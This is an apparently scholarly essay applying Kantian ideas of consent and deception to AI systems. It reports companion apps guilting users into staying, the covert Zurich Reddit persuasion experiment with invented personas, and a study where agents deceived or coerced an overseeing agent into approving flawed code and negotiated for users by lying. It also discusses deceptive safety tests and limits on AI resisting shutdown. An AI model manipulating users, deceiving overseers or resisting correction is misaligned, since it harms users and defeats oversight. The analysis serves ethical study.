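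If the hospital gave Ruth an app that recommended the operation, she could ask it her three questions and would probably get fluent answers. Monti thinks those answers would derive from claims people made in the app's training texts. He calls chatbots "linguistic machines", meaning that they converse impressively without being agents who seek an understanding with anyone. He allows that a chatbot that could show Ruth the sources behind its recommendation would treat her more like someone who is owed reasons.

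Monti adds that a chatbot can't question and revise the rules its developers impose. If they ban a word, it can't use the word or contest the ban. This argument is less convincing as it stands, because a chatbot can produce a good criticism of a rule while still following it. Call-centre workers can't rewrite their scripts either. Monti could answer that a worker can refuse to read out a line she thinks is dishonest, take the matter to her union or resign, because she has a life outside her job.

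His more original point concerns the words people use to understand themselves. Someone deciding whether she has been a good daughter needs words such as "selfish" and "loyal", and she learns what they mean partly by arguing about them with other people. Monti fears what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a person's rich or half-formed values give way to a version supplied by an institution. For example, a walker who used to enjoy the woods now cares about her daily step count. Monti thinks chatbots could cause this more subtly than a step counter does, because they adapt their language to each user. If a popular chatbot described every family quarrel as a failure to respect boundaries, many people might come to describe their own quarrels that way.

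He thinks the companies and governments that control such systems can dominate the public in Pettit's sense, meaning that they can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. He presents this as a risk and doesn't claim to have measured it. If he is right, the power condition has a limit, because a user can close the chat whenever she likes but can't prevent changes in how everyone around her has learned to talk.

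### Does politeness to a chatbot demean the user?

Suppose Owen snaps at a chatbot and then types, "Sorry, that was rude of me." The philosophers van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen argue that this apology is a subtle but significant violation of his duty to respect his own dignity. They understand dignity as second-personal, meaning the authority people have to make claims on each other. By apologising, Owen treats the chatbot as if it had that authority, but it can't recognise his authority in return, so his respect is misplaced. They add that companies appear to design chatbots to invite such behaviour.

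What Kant says about servility gives the argument some support. But Owen may not believe that the chatbot has any claim on him. Almotahari compares polite users to people who dislike mistreating a dog in a video game, although they know it isn't a dog. He suggests that their feelings come from a pretence that has spilled over into the rest of their thinking. Voinea, Register and colleagues similarly argue that talking to a chatbot means engaging with a fictional character. If so, Owen may not be lowering himself before the chatbot, just as someone who shouts "Don't go in there!" at a film isn't lowering himself before the actress.

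Mosti, in *‘From Now On, I Choose How to Act’*, replies from what she calls the first-person standpoint, which starts from how an agent reflects on her own actions. She agrees that chatbots needn't be moral agents or reciprocate, but she denies that a relationship requires either. A chatbot can guide what its user does, and the user's self-consciousness is enough to make this guidance matter morally. She draws on Korsgaard, who holds that our capacity to reflect on our actions gives us authority over ourselves.

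Mosti's reply changes the question from what the chatbot can return to what Owen is doing with his own agency, but it doesn't refute the claim that his apology misfires. He may apologise because he doesn't want to make a habit of rudeness, which seems a self-respecting reason. But if he cancels dinner with his sister because he thinks the chatbot will be lonely, he has subordinated his own plans to a claim that nobody is making.

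### What users must know

Suppose Joan has moved to Dublin, and her next call about a night shelter comes from an AI voice agent. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must have this information from the start of the first interaction. The only general exception is where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, circumspect and observant person, and the Commission wants regulators to read it narrowly. A separate exception covers some law-enforcement systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

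Mondaq's legal briefing *Is It A Bot?* reports that the disclosure duty covers AI companions and agents that phone people for a business, and that an agent acting for someone must identify that person or organisation. A coding assistant that only professional developers use can count as obviously AI, but a robotic pet that imitates a real one can't. Children, elderly users and people seeking medical or legal advice are likely to need reminders after the first notice. A second briefing, *Using AI In Your Business?*, adds that a label such as "your assistant" is too vague and a notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough. Much of this detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

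Korsgaard's condition doesn't always require the hearer to know that the speaker is an AI. If Joan rings a number to find out when the last train leaves, she can assent to the exchange without knowing whether a person or a machine is reading the timetable. But when the shelter calls, she may stay on the line because she doesn't want to spoil a volunteer's evening, and a charity that hopes she will do so is relying on her mistaken belief that the caller is a person. Telling the hearer on both calls is still a sensible rule, because the charity can't tell which people would care and it takes only one sentence at the start of the call.

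Joan also needs to know whose purposes the agent serves. The rule about identifying the organisation helps, but she can know an organisation's name without knowing its aims. If the agency behind the call keeps £16 of every £40, as Peter's did, she is no better able to agree to that when a machine leaves it out than when a person does.

Article 50 requires less disclosure about how a system adapts to its user. Organisations that use an emotion recognition system must tell people that it is operating, but the Commission says this rule doesn't require them to explain its purpose. So Joan could learn that an app is reading her face without learning that it offers her an upgrade when she looks sad. The Article also contains no general duty to explain how a chatbot uses what it has stored about someone to adjust its replies.

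A complete explanation of how a chatbot adapts to a user would be impossible, and no user would read it. Korsgaard's test gives a more manageable requirement, which is to disclose the adaptations that would work less well if the user knew about them. Using shorter words for a ten-year-old would help her just as much if she knew why the chatbot did it. But if a company has found that users buy more when its chatbot mentions a dead parent, the tactic would probably work less well if they knew the reason. The company has to disclose this kind of adaptation, and it would be better to stop using it.

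### When a label makes no difference

Experiments suggest that people may find an AI's argument just as persuasive when they know an AI wrote it. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

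Labels do have an effect in other settings. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people consider it less accurate and less willing to share it. The effect was the same whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. It was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline as false. Readers may depend more on a headline's source because a headline offers no argument, whereas readers of the policy messages could consider the reasons given.

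Under the knowledge condition, a reader is entitled to know that an argument comes from a machine, even if she would find it convincing anyway. Similarly, the borrower in Kant's example had to tell the lender the truth even if the lender would have given him the money regardless. The first result would count heavily against a label meant to protect people from persuasion, but this condition has a different purpose. The reader might also use the knowledge in ways the experiment didn't measure, for instance by not reading the message.

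The null result also suggests that a campaign loses little by labeling its messages as AI-written, at least for short arguments about policy, and that its persuasion doesn't depend on hiding the author. This makes it harder for a campaign to defend leaving the label off by claiming it would make the messages less persuasive. But the result is an average, and some readers may care a great deal who wrote a message. For them, authorship could be what Bromwich and Millum call a deal breaker.

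### Companions that don't let go

Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) quote the website of the companion app Replika, which offers users "The AI companion who cares" and promises that it is always on their side. Users can delete such an app, so they seem to have all the power they need.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 real farewells on the six most downloaded companion apps and found manipulative replies to more than a third of them. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or suggested that it would suffer without her. In others, it hinted at something she would miss, carried on as though she hadn't said goodbye, or described itself physically holding her back. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity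 and anger rather than enjoyment.

These users could still leave, and nobody threatened them with a real penalty. So a plain appeal to guilt does not violate the power condition, by the standard that applied to the mother with her Christmas soup. But the mother really would be alone at Christmas. On Almotahari's view, nobody owes a chatbot a goodbye, and the chatbot's appeal to guilt works by making the user feel that she does. She may know that it is a machine but lose sight of this while deciding whether to stay, and a label on the first screen does little to prevent that.

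A companion that ignores the goodbye comes closer to taking away the user's power. Ruth's surgeon did something similar when he took her refusal for nerves and went on arranging the date. The user can still close the app, but she can no longer end a conversation by saying that she is ending it. Designers could easily restore that power by having the companion say goodbye and stop. If they choose not to because longer conversations make money, they are relying on some users finding it hard to leave.

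### Persuasion tuned to one user

A good friend also adapts what she says to her listener, but an AI system may do so using information its user doesn't know it has, and may do the same for millions of other people at once.

The evidence on whether personalising its arguments makes an AI system more persuasive is mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 per cent of the pairs where there was a difference, but without them it did no better than people. In a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 British participants and 19 models, personalisation had only a small effect. Training models to persuade, and prompting them to include a lot of information,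 had larger effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The last finding matters more for respect than the size of the effect does. A user who gets twenty factual claims in ten minutes can reject any of them but doesn't have time to check them all. A company that trains its model to produce so many claims, knowing that more of them will be false, is relying on that lack of time. An opponent who gave her three claims and their sources would leave her more control over what she ended up believing.

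Users also need some control over how a company uses their conversations. Suppose Joan tells a companion app about her mother's last illness, and months later the app mentions her mother in an offer for a premium subscription. She can refuse the subscription, but she could not have stopped the company from using that conversation to sell her something unless it had asked her first or let her delete what she had said.

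### The experiment on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-controlled accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, and the moderators told members in April 2025.

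The researchers compared three kinds of comment. For personalised comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from his posting history. Generic comments were based only on the post. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had already won deltas in the forum. According to their draft paper, personalised comments earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and the third kind 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human commenters.

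Some of the accounts used invented identities to support their arguments, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. This makes the high scores hard to interpret, because some posters may have changed their minds in response to made-up experiences.

The researchers argued that they could only test AI persuasion realistically on people who didn't know about it. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that society needed to know what such systems could do. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The university initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

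In making the first of these arguments, the researchers in effect admit that the plan fails Korsgaard's test, since they say it wouldn't have worked if the posters had known. The posters wanted to have their minds changed, and they could ignore any comment. But they had agreed to hear arguments from other members, under a rule that excluded what the researchers were doing. Joan knew that some of the calls in the training scheme would be false, and she could drop out, whereas nobody asked the posters anything. The rule was as close as the forum could come to refusing in advance.

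The researchers could have asked for volunteers willing to receive some unidentified AI comments over the next few months. That might have changed how people behaved, though the posters still would not have known which comments were written by AI. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a copy of the forum's old discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it. The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

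The researchers stated in their instructions to the model that profiled posters that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. This makes their position harder to defend, because they evidently knew that consent was relevant and claimed to have it when the claim was useful.

The importance of the subject might justify setting the conditions aside in a real emergency, but this study could have waited for a better design. After the protests, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The posters at least found out what had happened. Someone who gave up an opinion because of the rape survivor's comment can now reconsider it, if he learns that his thread was part of the study.

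### What developers tell their models

The companies that build chatbots publish some of the rules they want the chatbots to follow. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models that, by default, they should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change users' understanding. Users could lift this default, for example by asking for a game that involves lying. OpenAI also told the models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. This is close to the rule Korsgaard attributes to Kant against distracting a listener from the reasons she ought to use.

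Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about small lies. It rules out even white lies, as well as false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. Peter's remark about the grant cut in March would break this rule. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. On this point the constitution requires less than Article 50, under which a user shouldn't need to ask.

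The constitution also says that Claude should appeal to people's emotions only when this is accurate and relevant, and that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The second point is nearly Korsgaard's test, but it depends on the speaker's comfort instead of on whether the influence would still work if the hearer knew about it. Korsgaard's test is safer, because a salesman can be comfortable explaining a trick to anyone who asks if he knows that hardly anyone will.

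Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about someone is engaging, and not because people feel compelled to return. A companion app that followed this rule would not pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. Such rules describe what developers want, and a model can fail to follow them, but publishing them still helps users by giving them a specific standard to cite when they complain.

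### People who let AI write to each other

Leah's father has died. Her friend Owen types "condolence message, Leah, dad died" into a chatbot and sends her the three warm paragraphs it produces. The EU AI Act doesn't require him to tell her that a chatbot wrote them, because its duties for deployers don't cover personal use.

If the message tells Leah that Owen often thinks of her father's laugh, and Owen never met her father, then Owen has lied to her, even though he didn't write the sentence. A message in which everything is true is a harder case. Leah will probably assume that Owen took time to think about what to say to her, and that may be what comforts her most. If he would be embarrassed for her to find out that the message took him fifteen seconds, he is relying on her not knowing.

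Battisti (2025), in *Second‑Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, discusses what happens when AI mediates communication between people. Andrea Lavazza replied with a Kantian argument and an analogy with asking a friend what to write. In his response, Battisti criticises the argument and clarifies the analogy. He holds that using ChatGPT as a co-author is at best compatible with the recipient postponing her judgement of whether the message is authentic.

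The analogy with a friend works for some messages. Suppose Owen, who is dyslexic, writes to Leah about his memory of her father burning the sausages at a barbecue, and has the chatbot correct his spelling. He could tell her about the chatbot's help without spoiling the message, because the memory and the decision to share it are his. A printed sympathy card is also acceptable, because Leah knows that Owen didn't write the verse and takes the card as a sign that he went out and bought one.

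Jess Hohenstein and colleagues found a similar division when they gave pairs of people computer-suggested replies to use while chatting. Using the replies made the conversations faster and more positive, and people judged their partners to be closer and more cooperative. But they judged a partner more harshly if they suspected that the partner was using suggested replies. For policy messages, by contrast, knowing that an AI had written the argument made no significant difference. Readers can assess an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it, but Leah can't learn from a message whether Owen was thinking of her unless she knows how much of it came from him.

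Friends who agree to let AI write for them don't deceive each other by doing so. If AI writes Owen's message to Leah, and her phone summarises it and drafts her thanks, they meet the knowledge condition as long as both know this is how they write now. But they may still have stopped listening to each other. When Leah next sees Owen and asks what he meant by the line about grief and the sea, he will have to look it up, because AI wrote it.

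## When the hearer is an animal or an AI system

When Leah's phone summarises Owen's message, the phone receives his words before she does. Nobody would say that he has to be honest with the phone. A Kantian can't explain this by saying the phone isn't human, because Kant's moral law binds and protects all rational beings, human or not. A rational Martian who lent someone money would have the same complaint about a false promise as Kant's lender. So whether a speaker owes a hearer honesty depends on whether the hearer has the capacity that assent requires.

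In *Interacting with Animals*, Korsgaard (2011) calls this capacity reason and distinguishes it from intelligence, the ability to learn how the world works and use that knowledge to get what one wants. Reason is the ability to ask whether what moves one to act justifies acting. A deer that smells smoke takes fright and runs, but a person can also ask whether her fear is a good reason to run. Only a being that can ask this sort of question can judge a proposal on its merits, and Korsgaard thinks that, as far as anyone knows, no other animal can ask it. A crow that solves a puzzle or an AI system that proves a theorem shows intelligence, but this alone doesn't prove that it can assent to anything.

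### Kant's duties regarding animals

Kant divided the world into persons and things and counted animals as things, but he didn't think people may do whatever they like to animals. In Korsgaard's summary of his views, people may kill animals quickly and painlessly but not for sport, and may make them work but not beyond their strength. Kant condemned owners who shot a horse or dog once it was too old to be useful. He liked to tell his students how Leibniz, after studying a grub, carefully put it back on its tree.

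Kant held that people owe their duties regarding animals to themselves, because cruelty to animals dulls the sympathy they need to treat other people well. On this view, a man who kicks his dog does wrong without wronging the dog. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, a summary of her 2018 book, calls the argument about sympathy incoherent. If a dog is enough like a human being for kicking it to be cruel, the objection to cruelty also applies to kicking the dog.

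Kant's better argument is that obligations hold between beings who make moral laws together and can make claims on each other under those laws. Korsgaard accepts that animals can't make laws, but replies that a law can protect those who had no part in making it. For example, a country's law against murder protects foreign visitors, and its citizens owe it to those visitors not to kill them.

To show that moral laws protect animals, Korsgaard starts from what people claim for themselves. When people act, they treat what is good for them as worth pursuing, and so treat themselves as mattering. But much of what is good for them, such as freedom from pain, is good for them as animals. Someone who decides that straighter teeth aren't worth a painful operation is objecting to the pain itself. She can't be defending her own rational choice, because she hasn't made one yet. Korsgaard concludes that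 people who claim to matter are making that claim for every being for whom things can be good or bad. She calls this the passive aspect of being an end in itself. The active aspect, making laws through one's choices, belongs only to rational beings.

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, rejects some of the central ideas of Korsgaard's book, though he agrees that people should change much of what they do to animals, especially in farming and experiments. The last step of Korsgaard's argument is open to doubt, since someone could say that her own pain matters because it is a rational being's pain. But she would then have to explain what her rationality adds, given that she objects to the pain because of how it feels.

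### Luring a dog to the vet

Animals can't consent to how people treat them. Korsgaard gives the example of a cat in a baited cage, who is "both tricked and forced" even when someone has trapped her for her own good. If animals are ends in themselves, this raises the question of whether people may interact with them at all. Korsgaard answers that people may do so in ways to which the animals would plausibly "consent if they could". These interactions must be fair, benefit both sides and let the animal live something like its own kind of life. She thinks this might allow people to keep pets, work with search-and-rescue dogs and perhaps take eggs from hens, but it rules out killing animals for food. She adds that social institutions must protect pets and working animals so that they aren't wholly at the mercy of individual people.

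This is hypothetical consent, which O'Neill rejected for people because it allows a speaker to overrule the answer they actually give. The danger is smaller with a dog, which can't give a considered answer about most things, though it can show what it wants.

Suppose Meg's terrier hates the vet but needs a vaccination. She puts a piece of cheese in the back of the car, and the terrier jumps in and eats it. She has caused no false belief, because the dog expected cheese and got it. But she relied on the dog not knowing where the car was going, so she fails Korsgaard's test as it stands. Suppose instead that she picks up the lead and says "Walk!", which has always meant a trip to the park. She has then deliberately caused a false expectation, so she has deceived the dog in the ordinary sense.

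Meg does not do to the terrier in either case what the borrower did to the lender. The terrier can't decide whether to have a vaccination, because Meg can't tell it what the injection prevents, so her trick doesn't take that decision away from it. She still needs a justification for the trick, and the dog's health provides one. She would not have that justification if she were taking the dog to a photographer to be dressed in a costume.

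Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, give more weight to what the animal shows it wants. They argue that animals can't consent, because consenting means intentionally changing someone's rights and duties, and animals don't have those concepts. But an animal can willingly go along with something or resist it, which they call assent and dissent. Their "assent" demands much less than Korsgaard's. If an animal is competent to decide a matter, its dissent gives it a right against interference, even when interfering would do it good. Competence varies with the matter. Their example is Esther, a house pig who has an interest in deciding whether people pet her and which toys she plays with.

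By this reasoning, the terrier is competent to refuse a cuddle but not a vaccination. If Meg calls "Walk!" to bring it within reach of a visitor who wants to hold it, she is tricking it to get round a refusal she ought to accept. Even when she is taking it to the vet, using the cheese is better than calling "Walk!", because the terrier understands very few words and she would be making one of them less reliable.

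### Whether machines can have a claim to respect

An AI system could qualify for respect as people do, by having reason, or as Korsgaard thinks animals do, by being something for which things can be good or bad. The Kantian argument that we owe chatbots nothing is that they qualify in neither way. Mosti cites Dieter Schönecker, and Benossi and Bernecker, for the view that people aren't in a relationship with a chatbot if it isn't an agent.

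Kant's premises support a similar conclusion. He holds that only a being capable of morality can be an end in itself, because only such a being can help to make moral laws. A chatbot has whatever goals its training and instructions give it. It can write well about whether it ought to pursue them, but that doesn't prove that it has asked itself the question, since it learned from the writing of many people who had. Korsgaard's argument about animals doesn't apply to a chatbot that has no experiences either, because being switched off wouldn't be bad for it, whereas a dog is worse off if nobody feeds it. These arguments depend on what a system is like, so they leave open whether some later system could qualify.

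In *On Respect for Robots*, Tigard (2023) thinks people may have good reasons to maintain respectful relations with some machines. Kantians usually say that people deserve respect because they have dignity. Tigard uses Sensen's reading of Kant to put respect before dignity, so people can respect a robot without first finding a special value in it.

This removes one obstacle, but it doesn't settle whom the requirement of respect covers. Sensen's reading covers Nina in her psychotic episode because she is plainly one of the people Kant was writing about. Tigard needs a further reason to include a care robot but not a dishwasher. Even a good reason to be polite to a robot may not establish a duty owed to it. Parents might stop a child from screaming at a talking toy because they don't want her to get used to screaming. Kant argues the same way about animals, but the argument is more convincing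 about toys because it leaves out the animal's own complaint, and toys have none.

### False situations in tests

If some AI system did qualify, its developer would probably be telling it many things that aren't true. To find out whether the system misbehaves when it gets the chance, a tester might tell it that it is managing a company's email and let it come across an unguarded password. The company doesn't exist, and the test would be useless if the system knew that. Considered alone, the test depends on the hearer's ignorance as much as the false promise does.

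Lukas Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), lists four reasons for giving AI systems false information. Developers may want to keep dangerous knowledge from them, stop them from getting around safety measures, test them with fake opportunities to do harm, or study how they behave in strange situations. Finnveden thinks developers could get most of the benefit of the first three without deception by telling the system that some of what it has seen on these subjects is false, but not which parts. He also suggests telling some copies of the system about the practice and letting them object or negotiate.

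This resembles Joan's practice calls, except that Joan could drop out and could check what the charity told her by asking a neighbour or looking it up. Everything an AI system has seen came to it through its developer in one way or another. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) calls this an "unusually vulnerable epistemic position". If anything the system hears may be part of a test, the assurance that the tests have limits may be part of one too.

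Finnveden proposes three ways to keep some communication trustworthy:

- Developers never fake the kinds of offer they may one day want to make in earnest, such as paying a system to reveal that its goals conflict with theirs.
- They choose a string of characters and never lie to a system when that string is present.
- They compensate systems that suffer harm by helping people, especially systems that they deceived.

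Forethought turns these ideas into a policy for an imaginary company. Only designated administrators could put statements between "honesty tags", and the company would filter the tags out of everyone else's messages. An officer would review every use each quarter. False statements could still appear between the tags in a model's initial training text, or in tests of models trained to expect false statements there.

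The tags are the most promising of these ideas for meeting the knowledge condition, because the system could tell when the promise of honesty applied. Compensation is no substitute, just as the man who voted with someone else's registration card couldn't give her back her choice by paying her. Finnveden's main aim is also to make bargains with AI systems credible, although he thinks deceiving them may sometimes be morally wrong too. Like Kant's self-interested shopkeeper, a developer that cared only about bargains would be doing the right thing for a bad reason. It would also have no reason to be honest with a system whose help it didn't need.

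Finnveden objects to a past experiment in which a model confessed in a situation much like a deal and the researchers didn't follow through. He prefers one in which Ryan Greenblatt tested whether Claude would accept a deal to reveal its misalignment. The researchers kept their main commitments, and the model welfare lead explained the full situation when Claude asked. But the original prompt had included false statements about how Anthropic trains its models.

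In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it cares about being honest with Claude, but has to balance this against the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to run for real. It hopes to find ways to help Claude "trust us when it counts". That is a reasonable aim, but Claude would also need some way to recognise those occasions.

### Agreement that the speaker has trained

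Unlike Ruth's surgeon, who hadn't shaped his patient's preferences, a developer can shape what an AI system wants before asking it anything. Suppose a company trains a system to want to answer customers' complaints all day, truthfully tells it how and why it was trained this way, and offers it a free choice about whether to do the work. The system agrees, and the company would have accepted a refusal. The system has knowledge and power, and the company passes Korsgaard's test. Yet by training it to want the work, the company settled the system's answer in advance, at least as thoroughly as the borrower settled the lender's.

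In normal assent, one party makes a proposal and another judges it by her own standards. If the company has trained those standards into an AI system in order to get a yes, the yes is mainly evidence that the training worked. Giving the system more power, such as a veto over changes to its training, wouldn't help, because it would use the veto according to preferences that earlier training had given it. The company also couldn't have asked for assent before the first training, because there was no one yet who could give it.

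Parents shape their children's preferences too, and the children still grow up able to agree to things, so agreement can still count when someone else shaped the preference behind it. The problem arises when the person asking for agreement shaped the preference in order to get it. Anthropic makes the comparison with parents itself, but points out that it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial incentive as well. Children also pick up preferences from teachers and friends, and most parents aren't raising a child to accept a particular job from them.

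Finnveden considers creating AI systems whose values make them especially willing to trade with people. He thinks this is acceptable as long as the systems wouldn't prefer never to have existed. He would object to training a system to accept a deal by giving it false beliefs, but not necessarily to training that helped it appreciate true facts. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't help us judge the complaints system, which has no false beliefs.

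This difficulty arose in practice when Anthropic showed four of its models its constitution and asked each 25 times whether it endorsed the document. hugobowne's summary, also called *Claude’s Constitution*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its first sentence every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly endorsed the document in only 16 per cent of its answers. Because Anthropic uses the document in training, a yes is weak evidence of independent agreement. A no would be more informative, unless Anthropic had also trained the model to sound independent. thezvi's *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* adds that what models say about their own welfare depends heavily on the circumstances of the conversation.

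Microsoft AI's chief executive makes a broader objection in Mint's *Why AI developers should not create systems trained to claim human attributes*. He argues that the constitution trains Claude to act like a moral subject, so its fluent statements about distress or preferences are unsurprising. He is right that such statements are poor evidence of a mind, but a model's denials of having feelings would also be poor evidence if a company had trained it to make them.

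A developer can reduce, but not eliminate, the influence of training on an AI system's answers. One way is to avoid training the system on the question the developer plans to ask. Another is to ask the current version what it thinks of a change before retraining it, so that the answer doesn't come from preferences the change produced. The developer would then have to decide which copy's answer counts, because many copies may be running with different instructions, and one may not accept what another agreed to.

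### A hearing without a veto

Anthropic mostly offers Claude a hearing. The company says it will explain its reasoning, develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, and seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. It has committed to interviewing models when it retires them and recording their preferences for future models. Claude may decline to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but it may not use lies or sabotage to stop Anthropic from retraining it or shutting it down, because people can't yet verify whether an AI system's values are good enough to trust. If Claude doesn't want to work for Anthropic at all, the company wants to know, but it will balance any changes against considerations including its commercial strategy.

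Anthropic doesn't make its use of Claude conditional on Claude's consent, as Kleingeld's account would require if Claude were a person. In that case, the commercial reason would be a poor excuse, since an employer can't keep someone at work against their will because replacing them would be expensive. The safety reason is better, because a system with dangerous values might ask for its freedom in the same terms as one with good values. But it justifies restrictions only while people lack a way to tell the two apart, and it gives developers a duty to look for one.

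Anthropic admits much of this. It asks what "sort of consent" Claude can give to research, and says that a wiser civilisation would be developing AI more cautiously. It also apologises for any unnecessary harm it is causing Claude, if Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally). Fortune (2026) describes this public stance as unusual for a technology company and says it separates Anthropic from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited prolonged, needless cruelty to its models since 12 November 2026. Users may still complain about a bad answer.

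### AI agents that influence each other

AI systems increasingly talk to each other, and researchers describe these exchanges in terms taken from human dealings. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues had one AI agent ask an overseeing agent to approve something it had grounds to reject, such as computer code with a security flaw. They told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. Each made approval more likely overall, and deception had the largest effect. Coercion's effect was less consistent, and the overseeing agents never gave a threat as their reason for approving.

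Smith and colleagues distinguish persuasion, deception and coercion by how the influence works. Persuasion supplies arguments or framings that the target takes into account, deception supplies false information, and coercion threatens and imposes penalties. They accept that agents may not experience harm, but say that others can threaten agents' "functional dependencies", such as their tasks and the tools they need.

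These definitions suit engineers who want to know how the flawed code got through, but they don't address whether anyone has been wronged. "Persuasion" here includes social pressure, which Korsgaard wouldn't count as an appeal to reason. "Deception" stays closest to its ordinary meaning: the overseer approves the code because of something false, much as the lender hands over the money. "Coercion" changes the most. A mugger's victim gives up her wallet to avoid a worse loss. If nothing can be bad for an agent, taking away its tools threatens it only in the sense that a chess move threatens a queen. Some agents in the study also threatened to harm a named human in the scenario. Outside a simulation, that would be a threat in the full moral sense, because a real person could be harmed.

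People can also be wronged through the agents that act for them. In another of the study's experiments, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, and an agent that deceived the other reliably got its user's preferred slot. Suppose Owen's and Leah's assistants arrange a dinner this way. Owen's assistant says he is free only on Friday, although he is free all week, so Leah's assistant moves her mother's visit to make room. Leah might have been happy to move the visit for Owen's convenience, but she never got to make that choice. If Owen knew his assistant bargained like this and let it continue, he has deceived her, even though the two of them have not communicated directly.
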